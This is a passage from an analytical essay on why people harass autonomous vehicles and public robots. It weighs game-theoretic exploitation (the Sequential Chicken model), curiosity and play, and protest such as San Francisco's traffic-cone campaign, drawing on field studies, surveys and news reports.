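A simplified game with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a pedestrian loses *d* seconds by giving way and considers a collision as bad as losing *C* seconds. The vehicle refuses to yield with probability *p*.

If the pedestrian waits, the cost is *d*. If the pedestrian walks out, there is no cost when the vehicle yields and a cost of *C* when it doesn't, so the average cost is *p* × *C*. The two choices are equally good when *pC* = *d*, which means that

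*p* = *d*/*C*

With *d* = 1 and *C* = 100, the break-even probability is 1%. If the car does not yield 2% of the time, the expected loss is two seconds for walking out and one second for waiting, so a pedestrian who knows the odds will wait. If *p* is zero, walking out has no expected loss and is always better than waiting, no matter how much the pedestrian fears a collision.

A hundred seconds is a very low penalty for being hit by a car, and Soni and Fox would expect people to value a real collision at millions of seconds. At one million, the break-even probability falls to one in a million. Ordinary inattention by human drivers is probably enough to reach that level, even if they never threaten anybody on purpose.

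If 20 pedestrians each delay the car by 3 seconds, it loses a minute. That minute would be a nuisance if spread over a half-hour trip. But if all 20 step out one after another at a single crossing, the car doesn't move for a full minute, and it stays stopped for as long as new pedestrians keep arriving every 3 seconds. This is the freezing robot problem again, even though each pedestrian saves only a second or so.

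The simplified game leaves out what happens as the two parties approach each other. If each party refuses to yield 1% of the time, both will yield about 98% of the time and end up waiting for each other. Real people decide who goes first by watching whether the other slows down or keeps coming. Sequential Chicken describes this process.

### Sequential Chicken

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model for two vehicles at an unsigned junction or, equivalently, for a vehicle and a pedestrian who is crossing the road away from any marked crossing. The model divides each party's path to the collision point into squares, and time into turns. On each turn, both parties choose a speed at the same time. SLOW moves a party forward one square and FAST moves it two.

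The vehicle is *y* squares from the collision point, and the pedestrian is *x* squares from it. Each turn leads to one of four new positions. The value *v* of a position is a pair of numbers, which are the average results the two parties can expect from there if both play as well as possible.

| | Pedestrian goes SLOW | Pedestrian goes FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle goes SLOW | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−1) | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−2) |
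| Vehicle goes FAST | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−1) | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−2) |

In the value equation, *v*(*y*, *x*) is the value of the small game in this table when both parties play its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither could do better by changing alone. The equation is recursive because the value of each position depends on the values of positions nearer the collision point. A computer solves it by starting at the end, where the results are known, and working outwards one position at a time. At the end, a party that has arrived has lost a certain number of seconds, and a crash gives both parties a large fixed loss. The calculation always finishes because both parties must move at least one square per turn.

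In the model, a crash occurs when both parties are on the collision point or one square short of it at the same time. Suppose both are three squares away. If both go FAST, they arrive one square short together and crash. If both go SLOW, they are then two squares away and will crash whatever they do next. They avoid a crash only if one goes FAST and the other SLOW. With no way to agree on who does which, each can do no better than, in effect, toss a coin.

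Soni and Fox report that each party's probability of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half, rather than certainty, as the two get closer. Further away, neither has much reason to slow down yet, because the other might do so in one of the remaining turns. The chance that a given party has yielded at some point grows throughout the approach but never quite reaches 100%. Two evenly matched parties can't both follow a strategy of certain yielding, because either could do better by speeding up. Once one party has slowed and the other hasn't, the contest is over, so both go FAST and the one that didn't slow passes first.

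The solution therefore includes a small chance of collision, which gives each side a reason to yield. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, present this as a way out of the freezing robot problem, because a vehicle that plays the game goes first in some encounters.

They also looked at unequal players. When a collision would hurt one party more than the other, the weaker party yields more often. The researchers suggest that someone in a hurry can rationally buy a large, heavy car because other people get out of its way, at least until they buy large cars too. An AV may behave like the weaker party against a pedestrian, despite being made of metal, if hitting someone could end its developer's business. Michieli and Badia similarly assumed that society is less forgiving of machine errors, so they gave an AV that hits a pedestrian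 a worse score than a human driver who does.

Sequential Chicken makes important simplifications, such as not letting either party steer, signal or stop completely. The ban on stopping keeps the calculation finite, but it makes the last few squares more dangerous than a real street, where either party can stop. The model also assumes all pedestrians have the same preferences and ignores traffic lanes. It shows why always yielding is a weak position in a contest over space, but it can't be used to estimate how many pedestrians treat crossing the road as a contest.

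How bad people consider a collision has to be estimated from experiments, and the estimates vary enormously. Camara and Fox describe pairs of people who walked towards each other in a laboratory and behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, participants facing a simulated vehicle behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing an almost unlimited amount of time. The researchers thought the laboratory walkers had treated the task as a competition. In 2026, Soni and Fox fitted the model to people walking in front of their real, very slow vehicle and again got a figure of 3 seconds.

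### Threatening people without hitting them

No responsible designer can program a car to hit people, even very rarely. If a fleet gave 400,000 rides a week, met 20 pedestrians on each ride, and refused to yield once in a million encounters, it would deliberately run into about eight people a week if nobody was deterred. The fleet would hit no one if everybody was deterred, but the company could not know in advance that this would happen.

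Human drivers also pose a risk to pedestrians, but very few decide beforehand to run somebody over. Camara and Fox note that if an AV killed someone because of a deliberate programming decision, the law might decide that the programmers had planned the death, which could make it murder rather than manslaughter. They call provoking occasional crashes "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution".

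Their alternative is to replace the collision with discomfort, which is much milder and happens more often. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones, including an intimate zone extending to 0.45 metres and a personal zone from there to 1.2 metres. A car that edges into the personal zone makes the pedestrian uncomfortable without touching them. Drivers already do this, and Camara and Fox (2020) interpret deliberately driving close to somebody as a signal to yield, and keeping a distance as an invitation to cross.

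The formula for the simplified game still works. If the discomfort is as bad as losing 3 seconds and waiting takes 1 second, then *p* = 1/3. The car would have to crowd about one in three of the people who step out in front of it, or about seven if 20 people did so on one trip. A gentler penalty spreads discomfort over more people but doesn't reduce the average discomfort the car has to threaten, because *p* × *C* must still be at least the 1 second that the pedestrian would save.

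This is a much better proposal than a programmed collision, but only vehicles that are already moving very slowly can use it, such as a delivery robot or a robotaxi edging through a crowd. At 30 kilometres per hour a car needs about 9 metres to stop, so it can't drive straight at someone, come within 1.2 metres and be sure of stopping in time.

The discomfort may also wear off. Camara and Fox define a "trust zone" in which the vehicle can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way. Standing there is unpleasant because the outcome depends on someone else's decision. A pedestrian who has learned that an AV never hits anyone has more reason to exploit it and less reason to feel uncomfortable there, so the discomfort could become a weaker deterrent.

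The model treats all pedestrians alike, so a car using it would frighten confused children and people crossing where they have priority, as well as opportunists. The legal position is also unclear. Camara and Fox report that the UK Law Commission considered Sequential Chicken in its work on automated vehicles. They also say they found almost no precedent for engineers building a system to deliberately harm members of the public, even slightly.

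### Why people might wait anyway

Many pedestrians and drivers act out of politeness as well as calculation. Tennant (2016), in *The 'ripple effect' of driving behaviour*, found that drivers often reciprocate, but tend to do so indirectly because most encounters are so brief. Some people in the later LSE focus groups expected human drivers to respond to well-behaved AVs by driving better themselves. One thought that AVs might eventually "cause people's own driving behaviour to evolve".

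Courtesy may not extend to an empty car. Brooks described pedestrians in Central Square, Cambridge, Massachusetts, who notice that a driver has been waiting patiently and wave the driver through. He thought they might take pity on a driverless car too, but would give up if it didn't understand the gesture or couldn't acknowledge it. Courtesy probably slows the spread of exploitation, but it protects the AV much less if people see nobody to be courteous to.

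Law could change the payoffs more directly. Michieli and Badia added a fine to their game for cyclists and pedestrians who cross without waiting for their turn. In the new version, the cyclist yields and the AV drives on, but the fine alone doesn't produce this result. It cuts the cyclist's score for riding in front of a stopping car from 20 to 5, which is still more than the 3 the cyclist originally got for yielding when the AV also stopped. The researchers also raised the score for yielding in that situation to 15, assuming that people would value obeying the new rule.

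They also assumed that the authorities would catch every offender. If the police caught one in a hundred, the fine would have to be a hundred times larger to have the same average effect. TechRadar suggested that cameras on AVs may make drivers more careful, since a number plate identifies the car and a collision can raise its owner's insurance costs. Pedestrians have less to fear from the cameras because they have no number plates.

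Habit also affects whether pedestrians step out in front of cars. In most places, they wait even when the law is on their side, though people in Manhattan are more likely to insist on their right to cross. Pedestrians formed these habits around human drivers, and someone who meets one robotaxi among 50 ordinary cars has little reason to learn a separate rule for it. The habit of waiting would be easier to lose in a neighbourhood where most cars are AVs, which would be dangerous if people then stepped out just as confidently in front of the remaining human drivers.

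The strongest restraint on people may be doubt about whether the car has seen them. Brooks wrote that on a dark country road he would climb into the bushes to avoid an approaching car, because he couldn't know whether its driver had noticed him. In town he looks for a sign from the driver before stepping out, and an AV has no driver to give one. In 2016, 73% of the LSE respondents feared that AVs could malfunction.

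In the simplified game, even a small doubt about whether the car will stop can justify waiting. Someone who considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds should wait if the chance that the car won't stop is greater than one in a million, whether because of a drunk driver or a faulty sensor. The claim that walking out is always the better choice holds only if the pedestrian believes that this chance, *p*, is zero, and no real machine is that reliable.

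But pedestrians can reduce this doubt by testing the car. In Brooks's neighbourhood, they already take a cautious step into the road and check that the car is slowing before committing themselves. Someone who does this in front of an AV takes little risk, because they can step back if it keeps coming and cross if it brakes. The exploitation view is most convincing at low speed and in good light, where a person can see the car give way before relying on it.

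## The view that most harassment is curiosity and play

The second main explanation is that most harassment is curiosity and play. Somebody who tests whether an AV will brake, for example, may not want to cross the road. In 2019, Eric Meyhofer of Uber complained that people were bullying the company's test cars, but he also called it fascinating to see people "testing the boundaries", according to Gizmodo.

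If most harassment is curiosity and play, serious hostility should be uncommon, and there is reasonable evidence that physical hostility is. The evidence that harassment fades with familiarity is much weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### Ten incidents in four years

Researchers who drove while hidden in a car-seat costume met little trouble. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* reports ten instances of griefing over four years. *Moral disengagement mechanisms in interactions of human drivers with autonomous vehicles* (Paschalidis and Chen, 2022) summarises them as a few pedestrians and one driver testing the car, and some verbal abuse.

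Ten is a low count for four years of work, but it doesn't measure how common griefers are. A car that goes out only for occasional experiments will meet few of them, even if they are common.

Moore and colleagues inferred that curiosity could be an important motive. They also suggested that some people were asserting dominance because the arrival of AVs had left them unsure of their own status on the road. Observers would find these motives hard to tell apart, since blocking a car looks much the same whether the person wants to see what happens or to show who is in charge. The difference matters because a wish to dominate AVs could easily grow as they take up more of the road.

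The researchers proposed design principles to counter griefing. They called the principles speculative and offered them to start a discussion. They wanted designers to plan for griefing until it subsided, but ten instances are too few to show whether it was subsiding.

### How often people test a driverless shuttle

Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) come closer to measuring a rate in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*. They analysed video from small driverless shuttles that ran through the centres of La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece in a demonstration project called CityMobil2. The shuttles had no steering wheel and travelled at 7 to 14 kilometres per hour. They mostly shared a wide space with other road users in La Rochelle and mostly had their own lane in Trikala.

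Cameras on one shuttle recorded a little over 23 hours of footage. Trained coders watched all of it and noted every time somebody entered the shuttle's path within about 5 metres, or stopped or changed course because of it. They sorted 516 of these interactions into five categories:

| What the other road user did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 85 | 140 |
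| Crossed in front of it | 125 | 61 |
| Changed course | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 22 | 15 |
| Tested it | 3 | 2 |

People tested the shuttle in five of 516 interactions, which is about 1%, or roughly once every five hours. They stopped to let it pass about seven times as often.

The tests were mild, and none of the descriptions includes a blow or any damage. In Trikala, a teenage girl walking with a group stuck out her leg as the shuttle approached, and two middle-aged men, on separate occasions, jumped in front of it to see if it would stop. In La Rochelle, two teenage boys ran backwards and forwards ahead of the shuttle. In the last case, a middle-aged man seemed to be communicating with the operator on board, so it may have been a joke between them. Three of the five cases involved middle-aged men, so this behaviour is not limited to children and teenagers.

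The same footage contained 14 near misses, almost three times the number of tests. Most of the people involved don't seem to have been provoking the shuttle. One woman was standing in its lane with her back to it, and several groups were strolling near the cafés. At least one near miss, in which a man jumped out suddenly at dusk, could have been a test. But inattention and confusion probably put more people in danger than teasing did.

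The estimate of one test every five hours is very uncertain. If tests happen independently and at a steady rate, a count of five in 23 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 2 hours to one every 14 hours. The coders also set aside some rare events that didn't fit their categories, including encounters with a stationary shuttle. The count could therefore omit people who bothered the shuttle while it was stopped, which is when a vehicle is easiest to harass.

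These tests may seem rare to a pedestrian, who could walk through Trikala every day and never see one, but a shuttle running ten hours a day would meet about two testers a day. Madigan and colleagues thought the problem might arise "somewhat regularly" while the vehicles were new.

### Asking children why they did it

In *How safe are service robots in urban environments?* (2010), Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues observed people meeting robots at a public demonstration in South Korea. Young people were extremely curious and, quite often, aggressive. The researchers called the aggression bullying and defined it in almost the same words that Liu later used for vehicles. They warned that it could seriously hinder the use of robots in cities and wanted designers to address it from the start.

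The same group of people showed both curiosity and aggression at the same event, so a curious crowd isn't necessarily harmless. But watching people doesn't reveal why they turn aggressive.

Researchers working with a robot in a shopping mall hallway interviewed children who had abused it. Children had insulted the robot, repeatedly blocked its path, and sometimes kicked and punched it. The researchers approached only those whose abuse was serious and included physical contact. Over 13 days, they obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine.

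Most of the children thought of the robot as human-like and had abused it because they were curious about its reactions or because they enjoyed abusing it. About half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing to it.

These results support the curiosity view, but it matters why a child is playing. A child who blocks the robot to see what it does will find out after a few tries, so that kind of play should wear off quickly. One who enjoys blocking it is also playing, in a sense, but has a reason to come back another day.

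The results also count against the idea that people abuse robots only because they see them as objects. About half of these children believed that the robot noticed what they were doing, and they abused it anyway. But the researchers interviewed no children who had left the robot alone, so the interviews can't show whether this belief makes abuse more or less likely. A young child whom an adult has just seen kicking a robot may also claim curiosity because it sounds better than other motives.

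Adults can mix investigation with enjoyment too. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) describes a 2007 video in which staff at the website DVICE tested Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. They hit it, smashed it against a table and strangled it until it stopped working. The tests were meant to show how Pleo responds to different situations, but the staff laughed throughout.

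It is unclear how far this view applies to vehicles. A robotaxi has no face and doesn't cry out, so it gives someone testing its reactions much less to watch than a mall robot does. It brakes, waits and perhaps honks. If people harass robots to see them react, they should get bored fairly soon with a car that always responds in the same dull way.

### Most people walk past

Indifference seems to be more common than either curiosity or hostility, at least in public places. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes a field experiment in which a human and a small humanoid robot called Nao each offered people free gifts. Several people stole from the robot or touched it aggressively, and nobody treated the human that way. But 388 people ignored the robot, compared with 17 who ignored the human.

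The researchers could not tell why people abused only the robot, but they suggested its novelty, submissive manner and height as possible reasons. Novelty can't fully explain the abuse, because the robot was just as new to the hundreds of people who ignored it.

*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) reports a similar mixture from a talking robot head placed in a large British church for three days. It describes ten kinds of unusual encounter, most of them innocent. Some visitors stared at the robot without answering it, others leaned on its equipment to photograph the building, and many children and adults touched its face. The researchers stepped in only once, when somebody tried to roll its head.

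They classed only one of the ten types as abuse. A group of visitors had been giving the robot increasingly irrelevant answers, so it ended the conversation, as its designers had programmed it to do. One of the group then directed a sexist insult at the robot. The group may well have begun by playfully testing the robot's limits, but the play turned into abuse when the robot stopped taking part.

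Verbal abuse is much more common than physical abuse. Strait and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 8% for explicit physical abuse, from the research on the mall robot, to just under 50% for verbal aggression. These figures come from very different settings, and some of the higher ones concern on-screen characters rather than robots. Supervision doesn't reliably prevent abuse. In one supervised educational project, nearly 40% of students abused a virtual character, often in crude sexual terms.

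The claim that serious hostility is uncommon is reasonably well supported for blows and damage, but not for insults. This is mostly good news for robotaxi companies, because shouting at an empty car doesn't delay it.

### Some people are more prone to abuse

Strait and colleagues tested whether people who abuse robots are also unusually abusive elsewhere. If curiosity about a new machine fully explained robot harassment, anybody might do it.

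The researchers studied tweets sent to two well-known humanoid robots with Twitter accounts, Bina48 and Sophia. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study marked these tweets as abusive or not, counting sexualised, racist and violent comments as well as milder insults such as calling the robot stupid. For each robot, the researchers randomly selected ten people who had sent an abusive tweet and ten who had not, for a total of 40. They then collected 50 other tweets from each person, 25 from before the tweet to the robot and 25 from after it, and coded all 2,000 for abuse.

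Among people who had abused a robot, an average of 15% of these other tweets were abusive. Among those who had not, the average was 3%. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 1.07. This figure is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

*d* = (0.15 − 0.03) / 0.112 ≈ 1.07

Psychologists usually call an effect size above 0.8 large. The spread was much wider among people who had insulted a robot, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points against 5 for the others. Some of them were abusive much of the time, while others were barely worse than people who had never insulted one.

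The researchers recognised two possible explanations for the result. People who abuse robots may have a lasting antisocial personality, or they may have been in a bad mood that week and taken it out on everyone, including a robot. Tweets from a different month would have helped to distinguish between the two. The study was also small and looked only at words, which take little effort to send, and someone who is rude to Sophia online may never consider kicking a delivery robot.

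Paschalidis and Chen studied drivers through the concept of moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse conduct that breaks their own moral standards. Someone may tell themselves, for example, that no harm was done, that the victim deserved it, or that the victim is no better than an object. Earlier research had found that moral disengagement predicted aggressive driving better than anger did.

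These excuses are easy to make about an empty robotaxi, which really is an object. People may also become more aggressive simply because they can't see a driver. Paschalidis and Chen describe a 1975 experiment in which a vehicle obstructed other motorists, and Turner and colleagues linked hiding its driver behind a curtain to greater aggression. The motorists knew that a person was there, so the novelty of automation can't explain the result.

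In their own online survey, Paschalidis and Chen found evidence that moral disengagement towards AVs is a measurable attitude. They also found links between drivers' personality, driving style and attitudes to sharing the road with AVs. The survey measured drivers' stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than their behaviour. But like the Twitter study, it suggests that drivers who are aggressive towards AVs are often aggressive drivers in general.

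The curiosity view is compatible with these findings if it claims only that most of the people involved are curious. Most people who bother a machine could be curious first-timers, while a few antisocial people do most of the damage. The tyre-slashings in San Francisco and the eggings in Denver, where police suspect one man in each city, look much more like the work of the second group.

### Does the novelty wear off?

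Novelty affects how people use robots. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) reports that in longer deployments, engagement drops or changes as the initial interest fades, and people's expectations of the robot shift. It is less clear that harassment follows the same course, because most field studies look at isolated encounters or pool those of different people, and few have followed the same people through repeated encounters. A steady level of harassment in pooled data could mean that the same people stay interested or that newcomers keep replacing those who lose interest.

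Madigan and colleagues thought that many people in their footage had met the shuttles only once or twice, and they left open what would happen once the novelty wore off. But the La Rochelle shuttles had been running since November 2014 when they were filmed in March 2015. In Trikala, the shuttles started in September 2015 and filming began in late January. All five tests therefore happened around four months or more after the launch, so testing had not stopped by then. It might have been far more common in the first week, but there is no footage from that week to compare.

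*It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 52 people who regularly encountered driverless cars in American cities. The most common behaviours it found were being more cautious around the cars, letting them pass, and waving or gawking at them. Some road users cut the cars off, slowed them down, or crossed recklessly in front of them.

People in these cities were still waving and gawking, which is a little surprising and suggests that novelty lasts longer than companies might hope. The interviews linked behaviour such as cutting a car off to the AV's capabilities rather than its strangeness, so it fits better with the exploitation view. Seven participants came from an online forum for self-driving-car enthusiasts and two more through their contacts, which may have made the sample friendlier to AVs than the general public. The interviews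 also record only what people chose to mention, at one point in time.

Familiarity can also create new reasons for hostility. Nordhoff and colleagues found that some of the cars' behaviour, such as getting stuck, was associated with changes in how people felt and acted, including frustration and anger. Strait and colleagues mention a delivery robot in medical settings that some staff used to make their work easier, while others treated it badly and locked it away when they could. The staff presumably saw the robot often enough to know what it did, and those who locked it away had probably found it a nuisance.

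Individual cases show that hostility can continue after the novelty of robots wears off. Whoever keeps egging Waymo cars in Denver must know by now how the cars respond. In January 2026, when Waymo had thousands of cars on the road, a man confronted one with passengers inside. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* describes him as very angry and "anti-robot". These cases can't show how common such people are, but more exposure to robotaxis seems unlikely to calm them.

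Blair and colleagues are more hopeful about robots in general. They expect daily exposure to improve the public's understanding of robots, and think this should help resolve some of the problems they saw. That seems right for people who mistake a microphone for a button, but the argument is weaker for people who understand the machine and still want to harass it.

### What to expect where robotaxis are ordinary

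To use invented numbers, suppose 1% of a city's million residents each test a robotaxi once out of curiosity, all in the first year. That makes 10,000 tests. If 100 people who dislike the cars each harass one every week, they add 5,200 incidents a year.

In the first year there are 15,200 incidents, and curious people cause 10,000 of them. In the second year only the other 5,200 remain. The company could truthfully announce that harassment had fallen by about two-thirds as people got used to its cars. But there would be no reason to expect a further fall, and everyone still harassing the cars would be someone who disliked them. The average incident could easily become more serious while the total went down.

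Curiosity wouldn't run out completely in a real city, because tourists arrive, children grow old enough to go out alone, and a company can revive interest by introducing a new vehicle or feature. The curiosity view therefore predicts a low but lasting level of testing in places such as Phoenix and San Francisco, much of it by visitors and children. It also predicts that a robotaxi on busy streets in Phoenix will meet fewer testers per hour than one on similar streets in a city where the service has just opened.

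Harassment could instead grow as robotaxis become ordinary, because people who test them out of curiosity can learn how to exploit them. Someone who jumps in front of a robotaxi for fun learns that it stops, and may use that knowledge when late for work. If this happens often, playful tests should become rarer in the cities that have had robotaxis longest, while drivers and pedestrians take the cars' right of way more often. A company would miss this change if it recorded only the total number of obstructions.

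## The view that people are protesting against what the machines represent

The third main explanation is that many attacks are protests against the companies that own the machines, the threat to jobs, the filming of people in public, or the use of city streets for testing. If so, better driving wouldn't stop them, because someone who objects to a company's cameras on every street would object just as much to a robotaxi that never blocks a bus.

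There is good evidence that people hold these grievances, and activists in San Francisco openly acted on them. It is much harder to show that the grievances motivate most of the people who kick, burn or slash the machines.

### The traffic-cone campaign

California's Public Utilities Commission was due to vote on 13 July 2023 on whether Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, could charge fares throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 5 July, Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars and for public transport, announced a "Week of Cone". A member told Disconnect that some of them had seen a cone disable an AV during Critical Mass, a mass bicycle ride. Cones were easy to find, and the group had already been looking for a form of direct action against AVs.

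Two people would run up to an empty robotaxi and put a cone on its bonnet, and the car would stop with its hazard lights flashing until somebody took the cone off. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) joined four members on bicycles on the night of 8 July, when they stopped three cars. On their busiest night that week they made about ten stops. The two companies had a few hundred cars on the road at night, and Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the campaign had little impact on its fleet. The campaign was much more effective as publicity, with one of the group's tweets getting about 4.6 million views and some 35 media outlets asking for interviews.

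The group tried to avoid bus stops, cars in the middle of junctions and cars with passengers. On 8 July they mistook a Waymo with dark windows for an empty one, and the woman inside swore at them. After that they agreed to call "clear" when they were sure a car was empty.

Their main complaint was about consent. One member described San Franciscans as "unwilling beta testers", according to LAist. The member who spoke to Disconnect also called AVs a threat to the city's climate, public transport and road-safety goals, and feared a repeat of Uber and Lyft, which had promised to reduce traffic but increased it. The group liked to say that all cars are bad, no matter who or what is driving them, an objection that more considerate robotaxis would not resolve.

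But the same member complained that the cars blocked buses almost every night. The city's police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents in six months in which AVs obstructed rescue work, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. Better driving would have addressed this part of the complaint and might have reduced public support for the campaign.

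The timing of the conings fits a protest, since curiosity or a wish to save time should not depend on when a regulator votes. The commission postponed its vote to 10 August, which the group called a sign that the campaign was working, although city officials were also objecting to the expansion. The commissioners then approved the expansion by three votes to one. By the end of August, Cruise said conings had fallen significantly, according to Electrek (2023).

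However, Cruise gave no figures and had an interest in playing the problem down. The state had also just made the company halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, so there were fewer Cruise cars to put cones on. KQED reported that members were still going out at night after the vote.

Earlier protests in San Francisco are better evidence that machines don't have to be driverless to attract this kind of anger. KQED describes activists blocking the private buses that took Google's staff to work and people throwing rental scooters into the bay. The buses had human drivers, so the protesters weren't exploiting an unusually cautious machine.

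### Jobs, cameras and public space

Ride-hailing drivers have the most direct economic grievance. A union representing Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says robotaxis are lowering their pay, according to Landymore's *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (2026). In San Diego, the transit board filed a formal protest with the state to try to slow Waymo's arrival. City councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, who chairs the board's taxi committee, said of AVs, "They literally replace people," and argued that only the rich would gain, according to The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026).

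In March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on the Waymo cars that had stalled during a blackout in December 2025. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company on the evening of the blackout. Futurism reports that the hearing became a rallying point for labour activists and ride-hailing drivers. The stalled cars gave them an occasion to argue about jobs, an issue that had little to do with the blackout.

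These drivers and their allies used unions, regulators and public hearings, none of which involves harassing a vehicle. Not all drivers are hostile to AVs, either. For *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021) interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers. One trucker said AVs would put many drivers out of work and "I don't think it's right", while an Uber or Lyft driver couldn't wait for full automation. Most of the ride-hailing drivers were students earning extra money, which may explain why some were relaxed about losing the work.

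The objection to cameras comes mainly from people outside the cars. During the June 2025 protests against immigration raids, a Safe Street Rebel activist described Waymo's cars to Gazetteer SF as "drones on the ground". Los Angeles police had already used Waymo video in investigations, though the company requires a legal request before releasing it. Passengers seem to mind less. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng et al., 2026) found that robotaxi users were typically indifferent to being recorded, and some thought privacy had already disappeared. Unlike passers-by, however, passengers choose to get into the cars.

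Other people object to giving AVs space at all. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, let Waymo use Market Street, which the city had closed to private cars. San Francisco Transit Riders called the decision "undemocratic" and "inequitable", and credited the car restrictions with a 40% fall in collisions on the street. Improving Waymo's software would not resolve this objection, because it is about a company getting access to a street that other drivers can't use.

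### What people told the regulator

Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 comments that the public sent to the commission about paid robotaxi service in San Francisco. The comments contain 2,283 sentences and date from February 2020 to three days after the August 2023 vote. Most seemed to come from people who encountered the cars as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers.

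Nordhoff read the comments and sorted the grievances into themes, then drew up a list of keywords for each theme. A computer program counted a sentence towards a theme if it contained at least two of the theme's keywords.

| Grievance | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Collisions, near misses and other conflicts | 76 |
| No driver to communicate with | 76 |
| Congestion and blocked traffic | 52 |
| Poor access for disabled people | 51 |
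| Data privacy | 42 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 |
| Too little public say, unequal benefits | 25 |
| Energy use and pollution | 21 |
| Unemployment | 19 |
| Harm to public transport, walking and cycling | 17 |
| Unclear liability | 16 |

Conflicts, congestion and unpredictable driving received 154 mentions in total, compared with 86 for privacy, unemployment and the public's lack of a say. This suggests that opposition depends at least partly on how the cars drive. Some commenters complained that AVs yielded too little, creeping towards them at crosswalks.

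The counts are rough. The count for illegal driving was zero and the count for praise of the cars' safety was one, although Nordhoff quotes people who had seen AVs run red lights and stop signs, as well as eight favourable comments. The word "unsafe" is a keyword for six themes, so one sentence could easily count towards several. The commenters had also chosen to write to a regulator, and their grievances may differ from those of people who slash tyres.

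### Opinion polls

Most Americans are wary of AVs. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% of adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, though people who had ridden in one were more comfortable. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 adults in May, found that 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their town and 31% supported it.

Jobs seem to worry people much more than cameras do. In the YouGov survey, 59% chose job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, 15% chose reduced privacy and 13% chose overly cautious driving. More people thought that driverless taxis offered more privacy (26%) than less. But the question was about riding in a taxi, so the answers are weak evidence of how people feel when one films them on the pavement.

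Behram Wali of the University of California, San Diego, analysed 4,631 responses from a Pew panel and warned of a possible public backlash. About 85% of respondents expected job losses, and nearly 46% expected AVs to widen the gap between rich and poor, according to HealthDay. The responses may be several years old, because Pew Research Center reported on similar questions in March 2022.

San Francisco, where the cone campaign took place, has become much friendlier to AVs. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by GrowSF, a local advocacy group that welcomed the result, found that voter support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll, republished by Mass Transit, 42% of voters considered self-driving cars a good thing and 18% viewed them negatively. Self-described progressives were the exception,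 with slightly more against than in favour.

The fire in Chinatown and the Tenderloin tyre-slashings both happened while support was rising, so serious attacks can occur without a hostile public. Strong opponents, at 16% of the city's roughly half a million registered voters, would number about 80,000. Hardly any of them can have attacked a robotaxi, or the cars could not operate. Dislike of AVs may contribute to an attack, but something else must explain why so few of the people who dislike them attack one.

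None of these polls measures sympathy for vandalism. Someone can oppose robotaxis in their town and still want the police to arrest a person who burns one.

### How many attackers are protesters?

Few attackers have explained themselves. Erik O'Polka, a 37-year-old who received a warning after confrontations with Waymo's vans in Chandler, said "There are other places they can test," according to Quartz's *I don't want to be their real-world mistake*. The San Francisco activists also objected to testing on public streets. The Denver eggings suggest a grudge, but its cause is unclear.

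Even detailed footage can leave the motive unclear. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) describes a man who followed a robotic rubbish bin, asking passers-by who was responsible for it. When one said they loved the robots, he pulled the bin over. The researchers assumed that he associated the robots with surveillance. His questions show that he cared who was responsible for the robot, which makes it less likely that he was just curious how it would react, but he could equally have been angry about jobs or a company using the street.

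Experts who comment on the attacks offer other explanations besides protest. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suggested to The Washington Post that people are "tired of and fearful of tech" that seems to come at them from every side, but she also expected some people simply to take advantage of a car without a driver. Ryan Calo, a law professor who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, discussed the vandalism in a podcast that KQED described as tracing it to collective anxiety over AI. The lab's *Waymos’ lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025) quotes him giving an explanation closer to thrill-seeking, that Waymo's cars don't look like people and are "more thrilling to vandalize than a mailbox".

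Calo didn't expect people to treat something that felt more like a person the same way. But hitchBOT had a head and arms, and most of the children who abused the mall robot thought of it as human-like. A human appearance evidently doesn't prevent attacks, though it might make them less common.

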